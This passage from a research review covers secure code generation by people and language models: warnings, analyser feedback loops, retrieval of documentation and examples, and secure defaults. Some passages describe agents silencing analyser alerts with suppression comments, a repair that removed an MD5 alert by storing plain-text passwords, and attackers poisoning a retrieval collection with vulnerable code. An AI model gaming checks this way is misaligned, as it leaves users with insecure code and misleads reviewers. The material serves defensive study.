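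Android Studio's existing checker, Lint, highlighted security problems the same way as any other problem. The researchers watched three developers use an early version of FixDroid that relied on highlighting, and none of them noticed the highlighting. The researchers then added a warning icon beside the line number. In a pilot with nine professional developers, all nine noticed the icon and only three noticed the highlighting.

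All nine participants read FixDroid's warnings, but eight still submitted insecure encryption code. At that stage, FixDroid offered quick fixes for the other two tasks, a network connection and a database query, but not for encryption. The researchers added an encryption quick fix before the main study.

In the main study, 39 students and professional developers did the same three tasks, some with FixDroid's warnings and quick fixes and some with only Lint. The odds of a secure solution were about 20 times as high with FixDroid, but the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 158). The share of secure solutions more than doubled for encryption and for the network connection, where the fix was to change "http" to "https", but hardly changed for the database query.

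The pilot and the main study together suggest that a ready-made replacement matters more than an explanation of the risk, but this isn't certain because no group in the main study received warnings without quick fixes. It also conflicts with what many focus-group developers wanted, though they had a point about context. FixDroid's quick fix for ECB switches the program to CBC, but the tool has no quick fix for a constant initialization vector, only a warning. The developer of the password manager described earlier made the same switch and then used a constant vector.

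### Interrupting the copy

Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, trained a neural network to recognise insecure uses of security APIs and used it to add warnings to a modified version of Stack Overflow, a website from which developers copy code. The site surrounded each insecure snippet with a warning, marked the unsafe statement and listed similar snippets without known problems. For 99% of the insecure functions, the team found such an alternative on Stack Overflow that served the same purpose. If a user copied an insecure snippet anyway, the site blurred the rest of the page to draw attention to the warning.

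Twenty-seven people, mostly students, had an hour to do five small tasks involving encryption and secure connections. The 16 who used the modified site wrote significantly more secure code than the 11 who used the ordinary one. The benefit was clearest in two tasks. For creating a key, 85% of working solutions were secure with the modified site, compared with 40% without it. For accepting only one particular server's certificate, the figures were 77% and 33%. The reported p-values are both below 0.001, but with groups this small they should be closer to 0.03 and 0.04.

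The warnings didn't stop people from copying insecure code. Both groups copied roughly one insecure snippet for every four secure ones. But people using the modified site more often discarded the insecure snippet afterwards and looked for another. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to the blurred page that appeared just after copying. That is plausible, but the same participants also saw all the other warnings, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the blurred page. The list of safer snippets mattered less than expected, with only 22 clicks in the whole study.

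Two tasks show how such a system can fail. In one, which involved choosing a TLS version, eight people submitted insecure code, all copied from snippets clearly marked as insecure. In the other, seven people submitted an unsafe initialization vector. Four had used snippets that the neural network had wrongly marked as recommended, and three had combined safe snippets into an unsafe program. A false "recommended" label may do more harm than no label, because it gives the developer a reason to stop checking.

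### Warnings about an assistant's suggestions

In all these experiments, the developer wrote the unsafe code or found it online. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) tested what happens when an assistant recommends unsafe code. The researchers divided 76 freelance developers among four conditions and gave them a password storage task. In three conditions, the developers used a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had manipulated to suggest MD5.

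The researchers tried three interventions: prompts to think about security, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and password storage guidelines from NIST and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice. All three raised awareness of security. But 32% of the developers who were notified about the insecure suggestion still accepted weak code and believed, often confidently, that it was secure. That figure combines everyone who was notified, so it doesn't show which intervention worked best.

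The result is close to that of the PyCrypto experiment, where 3 of 11 warned solutions (27%) stayed insecure, but the reason may be different. Of the three PyCrypto developers who kept their insecure code, one tried to switch the warning off and two ignored it, while many of the freelancers seem to have read the notification and still trusted the assistant. A developer who doesn't know why MD5 is unsuitable has to choose between the notification and the assistant's advice, which comes with working code.

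A caveat from the assistant itself avoids this conflict, but the assistant often adds one to unsafe code instead of writing safe code. When Firouzi and Ghafari asked ChatGPT for a "secure example for production", the code was no safer than before, but the replies now included warnings against hardcoded and constant values. Copilot similarly gave a professional developer a function that accepted every certificate, with a note to replace it before real use. A note like that is easy to lose when the developer copies only the code.

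Caveats are also least likely to reach the people who need them. Mousavi and colleagues found that Copilot was more likely to offer useful security recommendations when the prompt contained clear security instructions, which developers who aren't thinking about security don't write.

### When a model receives the warning

An agent that runs its own code receives whatever the code prints, so a warning from a library like the modified PyCrypto would reach it without any extra work. Developers can also set up a loop in which a static analyser checks the model's program, software adds any alerts to the prompt, and the model revises the program. This repeats until no alerts remain or the loop reaches a limit.

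Models can often recognise a flaw once somebody points to it. When Firouzi and Ghafari asked GPT-3.5 about a constant salt, it replied that a hardcoded salt is generally not good practice. But the researchers chose which lines to ask about, so the test didn't include the false alarms that an analyser would produce.

When Lunghi and colleagues gave newer models real analyser alerts, the models reliably produced code with fewer alerts but, as described earlier, rarely produced significantly safer code. One likely reason is that the analyser misses some vulnerabilities, so the models get no alerts about them.

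A rough calculation shows how much the analyser limits the result. Let *v* be the share of programs that are vulnerable at first, *r* the analyser's recall and *f* the share of correct alerts that the model repairs. False alarms matter too. Let *q* be the share of programs that are secure but flagged anyway, and *h* the share of those that the model makes vulnerable while trying to fix them. After one round, the vulnerable share is

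*v*′ = *v*(1 − *rf*) + *qh*

In the hand-labelled GPT-4o programs described earlier, 39% were vulnerable, Semgrep's recall was 0.54, and about 19% of all programs were secure but flagged. If the model repaired every real flaw Semgrep flagged and never made a secure program vulnerable, 18% of the programs would still be vulnerable, and Semgrep would flag none of them. With CodeQL, which had a recall of 0.34, 26% would still be vulnerable. If the model repaired only 77% of the flagged flaws, as in Rashidi's repair experiment, and made one in ten of the wrongly flagged programs vulnerable, about 25% would be vulnerable with Semgrep. The inputs come from different models and tasks, so these numbers are only illustrative.

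Some revisions remove the alert without removing the problem, like the repair in Rashidi's experiment that replaced MD5 with plain-text passwords. An agent that can edit files can silence the alert even more simply by adding a special comment, because Bandit and Semgrep both skip lines marked with one. Developers legitimately use these comments to suppress false alarms, so the public code that agents are trained on contains many examples.

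Compiler errors are more reliable than analyser alerts, since a program either compiles or doesn't. An agent that saw the errors from the Rust experiment could probably correct many of the calls to nonexistent functions. More attempts would then produce valid programs, but the misuse rate among those programs wouldn't fall, because the compiler doesn't check for hardcoded keys or reused nonces.

### False alarms and habituation

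People get used to warnings and stop reading them, which researchers call habituation. Nguyen and colleagues thought Lint's uniform highlighting might cause it. None of the experiments with developers lasted long enough to measure habituation, so the warnings would probably be less effective after months of daily use than they were in the experiments. False alarms make the problem worse, and *Automatic Detection of Java Cryptographic API Misuses* reports a significant gap between what detection tools do and what developers expect of them.

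The available evidence suggests that models act on warnings too readily. A model that starts a new session has no memory of earlier false alarms, and it may act on an alert that an experienced developer would rightly dismiss. On BaxBench, for example, models acted on Semgrep's false alarm about outside connections and broke the program. A developer in one of the focus groups described a similar conflict between heeding a warning and keeping a program working. He said he would ignore a warning about an insecure cipher if he needed the cipher to stay compatible with an old system.

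Precision matters whether a developer or a model reads the warnings. Developers who see too many false alarms learn to ignore the real ones, and each false alarm may lead a model to change correct code. Letting the model reject an alert and give a reason would probably help, as long as somebody else checks the reason.

### Checks that block the change

With a blocking check, the project's server runs an analyser on each proposed change and refuses to accept it while alerts remain, so the check doesn't depend on anyone's attention. But the analyser's mistakes then block secure code and let vulnerable code through. If Semgrep had checked the 1,080 hand-labelled programs this way, it would have blocked 432 of them, nearly half of which were secure. Of the 648 it accepted, about 30% would still have been vulnerable, compared with 39% of the full set. CodeQL would have blocked fewer secure programs,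 but about 32% of the programs it accepted would have been vulnerable.

A narrower rule that blocks only clear-cut cases, such as an empty certificate check, could do better. It would miss more insecure code but would rarely stop a correct program. *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub* analysed the history of over 50,000 projects to estimate the effects of GitHub's security alerts, security updates and code scanning. All three significantly improved security, but by very different amounts, which suggests that the design matters a lot in practice. The study has the advantage of covering real projects over a long time, so its estimates include developers who had grown used to the alerts.

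Any blocking check also needs exceptions for false alarms and for old systems that can't change. The focus-group developers worried about switching off even ordinary warnings. One had switched off a warning on his own machine and accidentally silenced two others, and another didn't want anyone to switch warnings off for a whole team. Exceptions need more protection when an agent writes the code, because it may also be able to edit the check's settings. A team can keep those settings where the agent can't change them and have a person approve each exception.

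## Do documentation, examples and lists of known mistakes help models?

Warnings and blocking checks deal with code that already exists. Another approach is to give the model better information before it writes any. The source of information made a large difference for human developers in the Android experiment, where people limited to official documentation wrote safer code than people limited to Stack Overflow but finished fewer tasks.

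Lu and colleagues ran the most direct test of this on models. They took 12 Java security functions from the GPT-4 study, each described in three wordings. Under each of 11 conditions, they asked GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B for 30 programs each per wording, which gave 23,760 programs in total. The conditions differed only in what the prompt contained besides the task.

### Searching a collection for the model

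In most of the conditions, the extra material came from retrieval, which means searching a document collection and adding the best matches to the prompt. It worked like this:

1. The researchers collected material that Java developers commonly consult and split the longer documents into passages of about 500 words. This gave 1,269 passages of API documentation, 1,645 from official developer guides, 7 from OWASP's security guide, 20 complete code examples and 13 short descriptions of known misuse.
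2. A search program, the retriever, compared the task description with every passage and picked the five best matches.
3. The five passages went into the prompt after the task description.
4. The model wrote one complete program, with no chance to compile or revise it.

The team compared two ways of searching. Keyword retrieval ranks passages by the words they share with the task, and gives rare words more weight. Embedding-based retrieval uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the task's, so it can find relevant passages that share few words with the task. For example, a request to encrypt some text might not mention initialization vectors, though the program will often need one.

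### GPT-5.5 without help

When the prompt contained only the task and a fixed instruction to write a Java program, GPT-5.5 produced 1,019 valid programs in 1,080 attempts, and 373 of those contained API misuse. That gives the three figures used to compare the conditions:

- *Validity*: 1,019 ÷ 1,080 = 94.4%.
- *Misuse among valid programs*: 373 ÷ 1,019 = 36.6%.
- *Joint yield*: (1,019 − 373) ÷ 1,080 = 59.8%.

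Besides the misuse in key derivation, key storage and secure sockets described earlier, GPT-5.5 had trouble producing valid programs for hostname verification (only 69% of attempts were valid) and certificate validation (64%).

### A reminder compared with retrieved passages

One condition added no information, only a security instruction. It told the model that it was a senior software engineer, that it "must always produce secure, modern code using the standard APIs" and that it should avoid outdated algorithms. In another, one of the researchers picked suitable passages for each function by hand. The table shows misuse among valid programs, with the change in percentage points in brackets:

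| Added to the prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| Security instruction | 53.3% (−5.2) | 17.7% (−18.9) |
| Keyword retrieval | 50.6% (−7.9) | 13.2% (−23.4) |
| Embedding retrieval, Jina | 25.8% (−32.7) | 5.6% (−31.0) |
| Embedding retrieval, Qwen | 27.8% (−30.7) | 14.2% (−22.4) |
| Embedding retrieval, OpenAI | 29.5% (−29.0) | 7.4% (−29.2) |
| Passages picked by hand | 21.5% (−37.0) | 9.1% (−27.5) |

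Llama needed the information, since the reminder barely helped. Keyword retrieval also barely helped, and it found at least one of the hand-picked passages for only half of the task descriptions. The embedding retrievers found at least one for 86% to 92% of the descriptions and cut Llama's misuse by about half.

What helped GPT-5.5 is less clear. A security reminder with no technical content halved its misuse, and keyword retrieval did about as well as one of the embedding retrievers despite finding worse passages. Any passage about security also serves as a reminder, so some of the benefit of retrieval may come from that effect. The experiment didn't test the reminder and retrieval together, which would have helped to separate their effects.

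For GPT-5.5, the OpenAI retriever gave the most usable programs of the four, with a joint yield of 91.4%. The Jina retriever had the lowest misuse but a lower joint yield, so fewer of its programs must have been valid.

### Which sources helped most

The retrievers chose very different material from the same collection. Three-quarters of the passages that keyword retrieval picked came from developer guides. The Qwen retriever took 62% of its passages from the 20 code examples, which make up less than 1% of the collection. To compare the sources directly, Lu and colleagues had the Qwen retriever search one kind at a time:

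| Passages from | Llama: valid | Llama: misuse | Llama: joint yield | GPT-5.5: valid | GPT-5.5: misuse | GPT-5.5: joint yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retrieval | 90.1% | 58.5% | 37.4% | 94.4% | 36.6% | 59.8% |
| Whole collection | 97.3% | 27.8% | 70.3% | 100.0% | 14.2% | 85.8% |
| API documentation | 85.3% | 45.7% | 46.3% | 98.2% | 23.1% | 75.6% |
| Developer guides | 79.9% | 39.4% | 48.4% | 99.5% | 14.0% | 85.6% |
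| Code examples | 97.5% | 21.4% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 10.5% | 89.5% |
| Misuse patterns | 85.1% | 29.5% | 60.0% | 94.1% | 0.0% | 94.1% |

API documentation was the least useful source for both models. This makes sense because a reference page mostly describes what a function accepts, and Java's encryption functions accept both constant and random keys. Llama also produced fewer valid programs with documentation or guides than with no retrieval.

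Code examples did well on every measure for both models. In the human experiment, participants who used Stack Overflow, which is full of examples, wrote the least secure code. But nobody had screened those examples for misuse, whereas the researchers had checked these 20 with CryptoGuard and by hand. A complete, safe example shows details that a guide leaves unspecified, such as where the salt comes from.

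The differences between sources are uncertain, however. Thirty programs written from one description are not 30 independent tasks, so the researchers calculated their intervals by resampling the 12 functions and their wordings. For Llama, misuse with API documentation was 17.9 points higher than with the whole collection, but the 95% interval runs from 3.3 points lower to 42.0 points higher. Only one of the eight comparisons between a single source and the whole collection, the one for misuse patterns with GPT-5.5, has an interval that excludes zero.

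### Why the lists of mistakes look so good

When its prompt included the misuse patterns, GPT-5.5 wrote 1,016 valid programs, and none contained detected misuse. Each pattern describes a mistake, explains the danger and gives a rule for avoiding it. A pattern about salts might read: "A constant salt lets an attacker test each guess against many passwords at once. Generate a new random salt for each password."

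The result overstates how much the lists help, because the researchers wrote the 13 patterns from the same 13 categories they used to score the programs. Every prompt included five of the patterns, so GPT-5.5 received over a third of the scoring criteria with each task. The reviewer wouldn't have counted mistakes outside the 13 categories, such as encryption without tamper detection, which is common in model-written Python.

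The overlap probably affects other conditions too. About 14% of the passages the Jina retriever chose were misuse patterns, and it had the lowest misuse of the four retrievers that searched the whole collection. The hand-picked passages also included the misuse patterns that applied to each task. The results for code examples alone are fairer evidence, because no example was written for the benchmark tasks.

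Such a list may still be useful. Many of the mistakes that models make with security APIs are well known, and a team that wants to prevent constant salts could reasonably tell the model not to use them. All 13 patterns would fit in a project rule file, so the team wouldn't need retrieval. The experiment can't show whether a list of known mistakes makes a model more careful about mistakes that aren't on it.

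The claim that the lists also lower validity is only partly true. With the lists, Llama's validity fell to 85.1%, from 90.1% without retrieval. GPT-5.5's validity was 94.1%, almost the same as its 94.4% without retrieval, but below the 100% it reached when the same retriever searched the whole collection.

### How far the Java results reach

One author picked the reference passages and reviewed all the valid programs, so nobody measured whether a second reviewer would have agreed. The programs were small and single-class, and they counted as valid if they compiled and called the right API, even if they didn't work correctly.

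The researchers also switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model can write out before it answers. With reasoning on, the model might have avoided more misuse without retrieval, leaving less room for retrieval to help. An agent could also compile its program, notice an error and look up the documentation itself. For an agent, the gain from retrieval could easily be smaller than 20 or 30 points.

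### Raw examples and trimmed ones

Retrieved examples don't always help. *RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) used a different kind of collection, 704 vulnerabilities from real projects with their repairs, and tested six models on CodeGuard+, a set of 94 security-sensitive tasks. An earlier method, which retrieves the most similar secure example and pastes it in unchanged, did not improve the results. The share of programs that passed both functional tests and a CodeQL check averaged 57.8% for the models alone and 56.6% with the example.

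Real repairs contain a lot of code unrelated to security, such as the details of one project's database. Shi and Zhang had a model summarise the repairs for each weakness type into short guidelines, such as replacing Python's `yaml.load()` with `yaml.safe_load()`. They also cut each example down to the lines that affect the repair or depend on it. With this material and a more elaborate search, the average rose to 64.1%. When they put the raw repairs back, the share fell by 10 to 11 points in all three models they tried, and two of the three did worse than with no retrieval.

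The Java examples were already complete, short and about the right library, which probably explains why they worked without trimming.

### Naming a mistake and explaining it

A list can be much vaguer than the 13 Java patterns. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested agents on 186 requests for new features in real projects, each based on a place where human developers had once introduced a vulnerability. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, worked under three conditions:

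| Help given to the agent | Working solutions | Working and secure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General reminder about security | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| List of CWE types, from which the agent picks the relevant ones | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| The exact CWE type at stake | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Even telling the agent the exact name of the weakness raised the share of secure solutions by only about three percentage points. When given the full list of weakness types, the agent picked an average of 7.2 per task, although about one applied, and often missed the right one. Some solutions became secure, but others that had been secure stopped working. The benchmark paper suggests that the agent may have concentrated on security and overlooked parts of the request.

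In *Inference-Time Safety For Code LLMs Via Retrieval-Augmented Revision*, Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2026) compared naming a vulnerability with explaining it. GPT-4 revised 240 Python programs from real chatbot conversations, all of which both Bandit and CodeQL had flagged. A plain request to revise the code removed 41.2% of the flagged vulnerabilities, and naming the CWE type removed 45.8%. Adding five Stack Overflow discussions about similar code removed 96.7%.

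Stack Overflow helped here because the researchers kept only answers and comments that discussed security, and used them to criticize a finished draft. Developers copied the empty certificate check even though commenters had warned against it, but a model that receives the warning along with the code can act on it.

The 96.7% figure probably overstates the rate of real repairs, because it counts alerts that disappeared, not flaws that were fixed. The method's performance also seems to depend on the test. It came last of seven methods on another benchmark, in a comparison published in *SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026).

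Unlike Lu and colleagues, Mukherjee and Hellendoorn found keyword search more reliable than embeddings. The results are compatible because Mukherjee and Hellendoorn searched with finished drafts, while Lu and colleagues searched with task descriptions. A draft contains specific terms such as `shell=True`, which keyword search can match to discussions that mention them, and a task description lacks these terms.

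### Working out what to search for

Matching security guidance to a task is generally difficult because the task describes what the program should do, while the guidance describes what can go wrong. To get around this, the system in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) has a model first write a deliberately vulnerable version of the program, then searches for guidance that matches that version.

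Gadey and colleagues use a similar idea. A planning model predicts which weaknesses a task might lead to and what the vulnerable code would look like. The system then searches 964 real repairs, arranged by the CWE hierarchy so that it can fall back on a related weakness if the predicted one has no entry. A second model discards matches that don't fit. If none remain, the prompt stays unchanged.

On CodeGuard+, this raised the share of secure, working programs for all five models tested. Gemma 4 31B gained the most, from 64.7% to 77.4%. Searching the same repairs without the hierarchy gave 73.4%, so most of the gain didn't depend on it. The share of programs that worked, secure or not, fell from 93.6% to 89.6%.

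Gadey and colleagues also report a score of 85.2% on 23 tasks whose weakness type had no repair in the collection, and take this as evidence that the method generalises. These tasks may be easier, since 85.2% is higher than the score over all tasks. The result would be good evidence if the models had scored much lower on the same tasks without retrieval, but the paper's comparison doesn't include that score.

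The small loss of working programs is a recurring problem. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used CWEval, another benchmark that tests function and security together. It found that retrieved guidance improved security more than a security instruction did, but could distract models from what the program was supposed to do.

### Retrieval or more attempts

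Elaborate retrieval uses extra model calls, which a developer could instead use to generate more programs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared a range of techniques with this alternative, using the same number of calls. The alternative was to generate several programs and keep the one that scored best in a ranking based largely on static analysers. On measures that the ranking didn't directly optimise, including two security benchmarks, generating and ranking programs matched or beat retrieval and four other techniques in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons.

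That is a serious challenge to methods such as SEEK, which Kadam's results suggest should at least be compared with this baseline. It is less of a challenge to the Java results, because retrieval there added a search but no extra attempt at the program. More attempts also help only if some of them are safe. For six of the 12 functions, every valid program that Llama wrote without help contained misuse, so choosing the best of 90 such programs would still give an insecure one.

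Retrieval did help with those six functions. When the Qwen retriever searched the whole collection, only 29 of Llama's 1,080 programs were invalid, so at least 511 of the 540 programs for the six functions were valid. Only 292 valid programs across all 12 functions contained misuse, so at least 219 valid programs for the six functions had no detected misuse, up from none before.

### When the examples are unsafe

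All these gains depend on a collection that somebody has checked. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, tested what happens when an attacker plants vulnerable code in the collection. When the attacker could predict the request and planted a single example, about 48% of the code from CodeLlama, an older model, was vulnerable. Some of that code would probably have been vulnerable anyway, so the planted example added less than 48 percentage points.

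An agent does its own retrieval when it reads existing files to see how things are done, so unsafe code already in the project can influence it without an attacker. Unsafe neighbouring applications had only a modest effect on new web back ends, but *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* reports a much larger effect in established C and C++ projects. In 20 tasks from five projects, agents filled in missing code at the site of a known memory error. The researchers prepared two versions of each project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was safe.

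The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. In one task, the agent read a neighbouring file with similar logic and checked that the data would fit into memory, as that file did, but it left the check out when the researchers had removed it from the file. The effect is probably larger here than for web back ends because the agents had to study the surrounding code to do the task.

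When the researchers asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of these failures. When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases, although a model's explanation of its own output isn't always accurate.

Warning agents in the prompt to be careful with existing code and not to copy its bugs reduced the harm in the C and C++ projects but did not eliminate it. In the web back ends, agents given this warning benefited less from safe neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style. The warning seems to have made agents rely less on existing code, whether safe or unsafe, instead of helping them tell the two apart.

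## Do secure defaults and simpler APIs protect generated code?

A secure default is behaviour that is safe when the programmer specifies nothing. It works even if the developer or the model doesn't get the right instruction, warning or retrieved example at the right moment. If a library picks a safe encryption mode when the code doesn't specify one, a programmer who doesn't know that ECB mode is insecure still gets a safe mode, and so does a model that leaves the mode out.

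### Why the default matters

In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. They argued that people are more likely to notice mistakes in such a system. If somebody forgets to write a rule, a user who should have access can't get in and complains. In a system that grants access by default, the same omission lets a stranger in, and nobody notices as long as everything else works. *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* (Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid, 2024) credits a later researcher, Gutmann, with adapting these principles to security APIs in his work on a cryptographic library.

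Green and Smith made a similar case in 2016. They argued that the designers of cryptographic libraries tend to treat programmers as experts who ought to know better, and that many security incidents follow from this. *Usable Crypto APIs*, a page from a collection of design guidelines, lists their ten principles for better libraries. Half of them match cases described earlier:

| Principle | A case that breaks it |
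| --- | --- |
| Defaults are safe and never ambiguous | Java providers use ECB mode when the program names no mode |
| Incorrect use causes a visible error | Java treats an empty certificate check as approval |
| The API is easy to use even without documentation | "True" for cURL's VERIFYHOST disables the check it seems to enable |
| Developers can reduce security for testing | A developer with a self-signed test server turns off certificate validation, and the change reaches customers |
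| Ordinary functions include the security features | Java checks hostnames on raw TLS sockets only if the program enables the check |

The last case shows how much a default matters, no matter who writes the code. Every TLS program in the Copilot experiment lacked this check, whether or not it was written with the assistant. If Java did the check by default on these connections, programmers would not have had to add it.

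In *Usability Smells*, Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid (2019) looked for signs that libraries break these principles. They read 2,491 Stack Overflow questions about seven cryptographic libraries, kept the 2,317 that were about the library itself, and sorted them into 16 kinds of difficulty, such as missing documentation or a lack of example code. They found the signs across the libraries, including NaCl and libsodium, whose developers describe them as easy to use. Like the Java questions that Nadi and colleagues read, these questions are better evidence that a library is hard to use than that it leads to insecure programs.

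### Making the unsafe call impossible to write

A secure default still leaves the unsafe option available. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes how Google removes it. Kern calls an operation risky if it is safe only under a condition that the programmer has to ensure. Running a SQL command is risky because the programmer has to ensure that the command contains no untrusted text. In a large program, that text may come from a different file, so the person who writes the call often can't tell whether the command is safe.

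Google deals with risky operations as follows:

1. Security experts wrap the operation in a module that is safe however the rest of the program calls it.
2. An automatic check rejects any other code that calls the risky operation directly.
3. The error message points the developer to the safe module.
4. A team that really does need the risky operation asks the experts to review its code and add it to a list of exceptions.

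For databases, the safe module accepts only commands of a special type, `TrustedSqlString`. A program can build a value of this type only from text in its own source code. In the programming language Go, the search for a shop's items could look like this:

```go
// Compiles: the command is fixed text, and the values travel separately
q := trustedsql.New("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?")
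rows, err := db.Query(q, user, name)

// Doesn't compile: name is a variable
q := trustedsql.New("SELECT * FROM items WHERE itemname = '" + name + "'")
```

The function `New` takes an argument of a private string type. Go converts fixed text to that type automatically but doesn't convert an ordinary string variable, so the second version fails to compile. The compiler only has to compare two types, whereas a static analyser would have to work out where `name` came from and might get it wrong. However, the rule also rejects some safe commands, such as one that takes a table's name from a trusted settings file.

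Kern reports that hundreds of Google applications use the safe database functions, and that none has had a reported SQL injection vulnerability in more than a decade. Hundreds of web applications built on the company's hardened frameworks have together averaged less than one report of cross-site scripting a year. These figures come from the company that built the system, count only reported vulnerabilities, and lack a control group. Still, SQL injection is so common elsewhere that luck is unlikely to explain a decade without a report.

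Google's Android team applied the same idea to programming languages. Around 2019 it began to favor languages that prevent memory errors, such as Rust, for new code. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, although most of the existing code was still in C and C++. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), which looks back on a decade of this work at Google, argues that responsibility for security should move from individual developers to their languages, libraries and tools.

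The method should work on generated code too, because a compiler rejects an unsafe call whether a person or a model wrote it. But Kern doesn't discuss AI-written code, and some of his assumptions about programmers may not hold for models.

### Simpler libraries in human hands

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, tested whether simpler libraries lead people to write safer code. They analysed the work of 256 Python developers from GitHub, who each had to use one of five cryptographic libraries. Some had two symmetric encryption tasks: create a key and store it in a password-protected file, and encrypt and decrypt a text. The others had three asymmetric encryption tasks, including validating a certificate.

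The table compares each library with PyCrypto, the most popular of the five, on the symmetric tasks. A figure of 2 means the odds were twice as high as with PyCrypto.

| Library | Designed for ease of use | Odds that a solution worked | Odds that a working solution was secure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyCrypto | No | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | No | 0.26 | 2.2 |
| cryptography.io | Yes | 1.7 | 19 |
| PyNaCl | Yes | 1.6 | 11 |
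| Keyczar | Yes | 0.10 | 25 |

All three simpler libraries did significantly better on security, though the estimates are imprecise (for Keyczar, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 95). Programmers using these libraries don't have to make most of the decisions that people got wrong with PyCrypto, which used ECB mode by default and let developers choose DES, an outdated cipher.

Most of the working Keyczar solutions were secure, but few solutions worked. Twenty people attempted the two symmetric tasks, and 16 of their 40 solutions worked, 12 of them securely. On the asymmetric tasks, 7 of 51 solutions worked, and 6 of those were secure. Participants blamed the documentation, and one commented, "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad". On a real project, many of these people would probably have given up and switched to a library like PyCrypto.

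Missing features caused many of the insecure solutions written with the simpler libraries. PyNaCl prevented encryption mistakes by not requiring the programmer to choose a cipher or a mode, but it had no function for turning a password into a key. People who had to store a key in a password-protected file therefore wrote that step themselves, often insecurely, with an ordinary hash function.

cryptography.io has two layers. The simple one, called "recipes", requires no security decisions, and the other, called "hazmat" (short for hazardous materials), leaves them to the programmer. The symmetric tasks mostly needed the simple layer, and the asymmetric ones mostly needed the other. On the asymmetric tasks, the odds of a secure solution were only about 1.5 times as high as with PyCrypto, going by the regression estimates, compared with 19 times on the symmetric tasks. This is good evidence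 that the simple interface made the difference, because both results come from the same library with the same documentation style.

Examples also mattered. Eleven people using PyCrypto chose DES, and nine of them named blog posts or Stack Overflow answers that contained insecure code. At the time, the first search results for encryption with PyCrypto used DES. M2Crypto also let people choose the cipher, but the first search results for it used AES, and nobody using it chose an insecure cipher. An example without an explanation wasn't always enough. The cryptography.io documentation showed a random salt without explaining why it had to be random, and people using that library picked constant salts more often than the others did.

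No library helped with certificate validation, the hardest task. Only 22% of attempts worked, and none of those were secure. Across all tasks, participants wrongly believed that 78 of the 396 working solutions were secure.

Dropout and scoring may have distorted the table's comparison between libraries. The participants were unpaid, and most gave up before finishing. People dropped out more often with Keyczar and M2Crypto, so those who stayed may have been unusually capable or persistent. The scoring may understate the benefit of the simpler libraries, because Acar and colleagues accepted CBC mode without tamper detection as secure, while the simple functions in PyNaCl and cryptography.io detect tampering automatically.

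### Automatic protections and optional ones

Many frameworks include safe functions that protect a program only if it calls them. Acar and colleagues cite work by Finifter, Wagner and Prechelt, who compared web applications built to the same specification with different frameworks. Automatic protections improved security overall, but developers readily forgot or neglected the ones they had to apply themselves. The five students who didn't use Spring's password encoder are a small example of this.

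Models can overlook an optional protection too. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven older models and assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, and includes two answers to a request for a Python function that sends an image to the browser. Google Gemini's code opened whatever file name the user supplied, so an attacker could request `../../etc/passwd` and get a system file. IBM watsonx's code used `send_from_directory`, a function in the Flask web framework that blocks access to files outside the chosen folder.

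Both models could have used the safe function. The prompt may have steered Gemini away from it by specifying `open()`, Python's ordinary function for opening files. One pair of answers can't show how often this happens, but it does show why an optional protection is fragile. A developer can lead a model to skip it by describing the code in a little too much detail. A check like Google's could have rejected the call to `open()` however the developer had worded the request.

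bcrypt, the slow password hash, is a better example of what a default can do. Patnaik and colleagues asked ChatGPT for secure password storage five times, and four of the programs used bcrypt. The researchers gave the five programs an average of only 3 points on the password scale, partly because the code didn't address the number of repetitions or the length of the hash. But bcrypt takes care of both. Python's bcrypt library repeats the hash 4,096 times unless the program asks for something else, so those four programs probably deserved the usual 6 points.

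When the researchers put the scoring criteria in the prompt, the average score rose to 5. The new programs used methods such as PBKDF2 and SHA-256, which leave more of the settings to the program. ChatGPT's code may have scored higher because it spelled out those settings rather than because it was safer. Reviewers who judge only the visible code will undervalue a library with good defaults.

### The same application in 14 frameworks

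To measure a framework's effect on models, researchers need to keep the task the same and change only the framework. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) did this with 28 web back ends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. Models had to write each one in 14 frameworks across six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks. The researchers could use the same functional tests and attacks on every version of a back end because these work through the application's outside interface. They also searched the finished application's database for poorly protected passwords.

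Of the 11 models tested, the newest from early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini did best, producing a working and secure program for 35% of the tasks. Across all models, attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. Models did worse in less popular frameworks.

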